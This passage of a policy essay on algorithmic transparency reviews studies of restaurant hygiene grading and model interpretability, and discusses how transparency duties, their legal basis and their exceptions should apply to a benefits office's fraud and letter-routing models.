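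For years, restaurant hygiene seemed to show that publicity helps even where an authority already has enforcement power. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Inspectors could close a dirty restaurant both before and after the change, so the main difference was what diners could see. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure rules of all kinds.

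In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using better data, they found no support for the claim that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades came in, so hospital admissions were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

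This removes the main evidence that the grades made people healthier, though it doesn't prove that the grades were useless. The rise in scores can't replace that evidence, because an inspector who knows that one more point will turn a B into an A may be tempted to award it. A fraud model's published results could mislead in the same way. If an office has to publish the share of flags that its investigators confirm, that share might rise because the model improved or because investigators became more willing to call a mistake fraud.

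Public grades are for outsiders, but a person who controls a system day to day also needs information. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether seeing inside a model helps such a person. Across several experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Participants could depart from the model's figure, so all of them had the power to act, and some groups also had full information.

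People who could see the workings of a model that used only two facts were better at predicting its output, but they did not make noticeably better use of its advice. When the model made a large mistake on an apartment with an unusual combination of features, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. In a further experiment, a message pointing out the unusual features largely removed this disadvantage.

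These participants had no stake in a real sale, and guessing prices differs from judging a family's claim. Still, the experiments show something the two-by-two table leaves out, which is that information and the power to act are not enough if the information doesn't direct attention to the problem. A short warning that the model was trained on few seasonal workers may help a fraud investigator more than a full display of its weights.

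The three studies count against both extreme positions. Publicity seems to have improved products that no regulator controlled, so tying transparency strictly to official control would lose real benefits. But publishing information didn't reliably improve health in Los Angeles, and showing people a model made some of them worse at supervising it, so disclosure alone doesn't show that a policy has worked. None of the studies varied both information and power in the same setting. A government could do so by giving one group of regions a public register, another a stronger supervisor, a third both and a fourth neither, and comparing how many wrongful investigations each group corrects.

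### What placement changes in practice

Putting transparency under its own heading changes little unless the text also specifies who can demand the information. Vredenburgh insists on a claim right, which lets a person require disclosure and obliges the institution to comply. If the institution can choose whether to disclose, the people who most need the information depend on the goodwill of the body they want to challenge. The GDPR comes fairly close to a claim right because people can ask an organisation directly for the information it holds on them. Article 8 of the Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, places obligations on states, so a claimant cannot invoke it against a benefits office.

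Small differences in the wording of a transparency duty can decide who benefits from it. Söderlund points out that the language versions of the GDPR leave it unclear whether people can demand information about the logic of any automated decision, or only of fully automated decisions with significant effects. On the broader reading, a claimant flagged by the fraud model could ask how it works even though a person reviews the flag, while on the narrower reading the office could refuse. Tying the duty wholly to oversight would avoid this dispute, but the claimant would lose out because only the authority could ask.

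Placement also affects the exceptions. If the purpose of transparency is control, an organisation has met its duty once the supervisor has the file, and it needs no special reason to keep the public out. If people have a separate claim to information, the organisation has to justify each refusal to the person who asks. Söderlund borrows a useful classification of secrets from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, which shows how the justification can vary:

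| Why the information is secret | Example from the benefits office | Reasonable exception |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would harm the public | The signals that reveal organised fraud | Withhold it from the public, but not from an inspectorate |
| Disclosure would harm only the holder | The supplier's code | Protect the code, but not the reasons for a decision |
| Nobody can put the information into words | Why a neural network scored one claim at 81 and not 79 | None, because there is nothing to hide |

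The last row is the most awkward for an organisation, because it can't provide the explanation and has no secret that would justify an exception. Kroll and colleagues note that choosing a system nobody can interpret is a design decision. Before buying such a model, an office that must give people reasons should therefore determine whether it could use a simpler one.

The two approaches differ most in practice for systems that a law regards as low-risk. If transparency is tied to control, systems that need little control carry no transparency duty, so the benefits office would not have to tell claimants anything about its letter-routing model. Under a separate transparency principle, the office would have to give them at least a notice, however harmless the model seemed.

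Taken literally, that principle would also require a notice for every spam filter and spelling checker, and people would soon stop reading the notices. One possible limit comes from Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to institutions that people can't avoid and decisions that seriously affect their lives. An office spelling checker doesn't qualify. Letter routing is a borderline case, because some of the letters are appeals.

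A good rule would therefore include a small duty to tell people when software handles something their rights depend on, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. This duty would apply at every risk tier, whether or not a supervisor exists. Requirements for explanations, case records and technical files can then depend on the stakes and on who is able to use them. For letter routing, the office could meet the small duty with two sentences in its automatic reply, saying that software sorts incoming mail and that anyone who has sent an appeal and heard nothing within ten days should call a given number.
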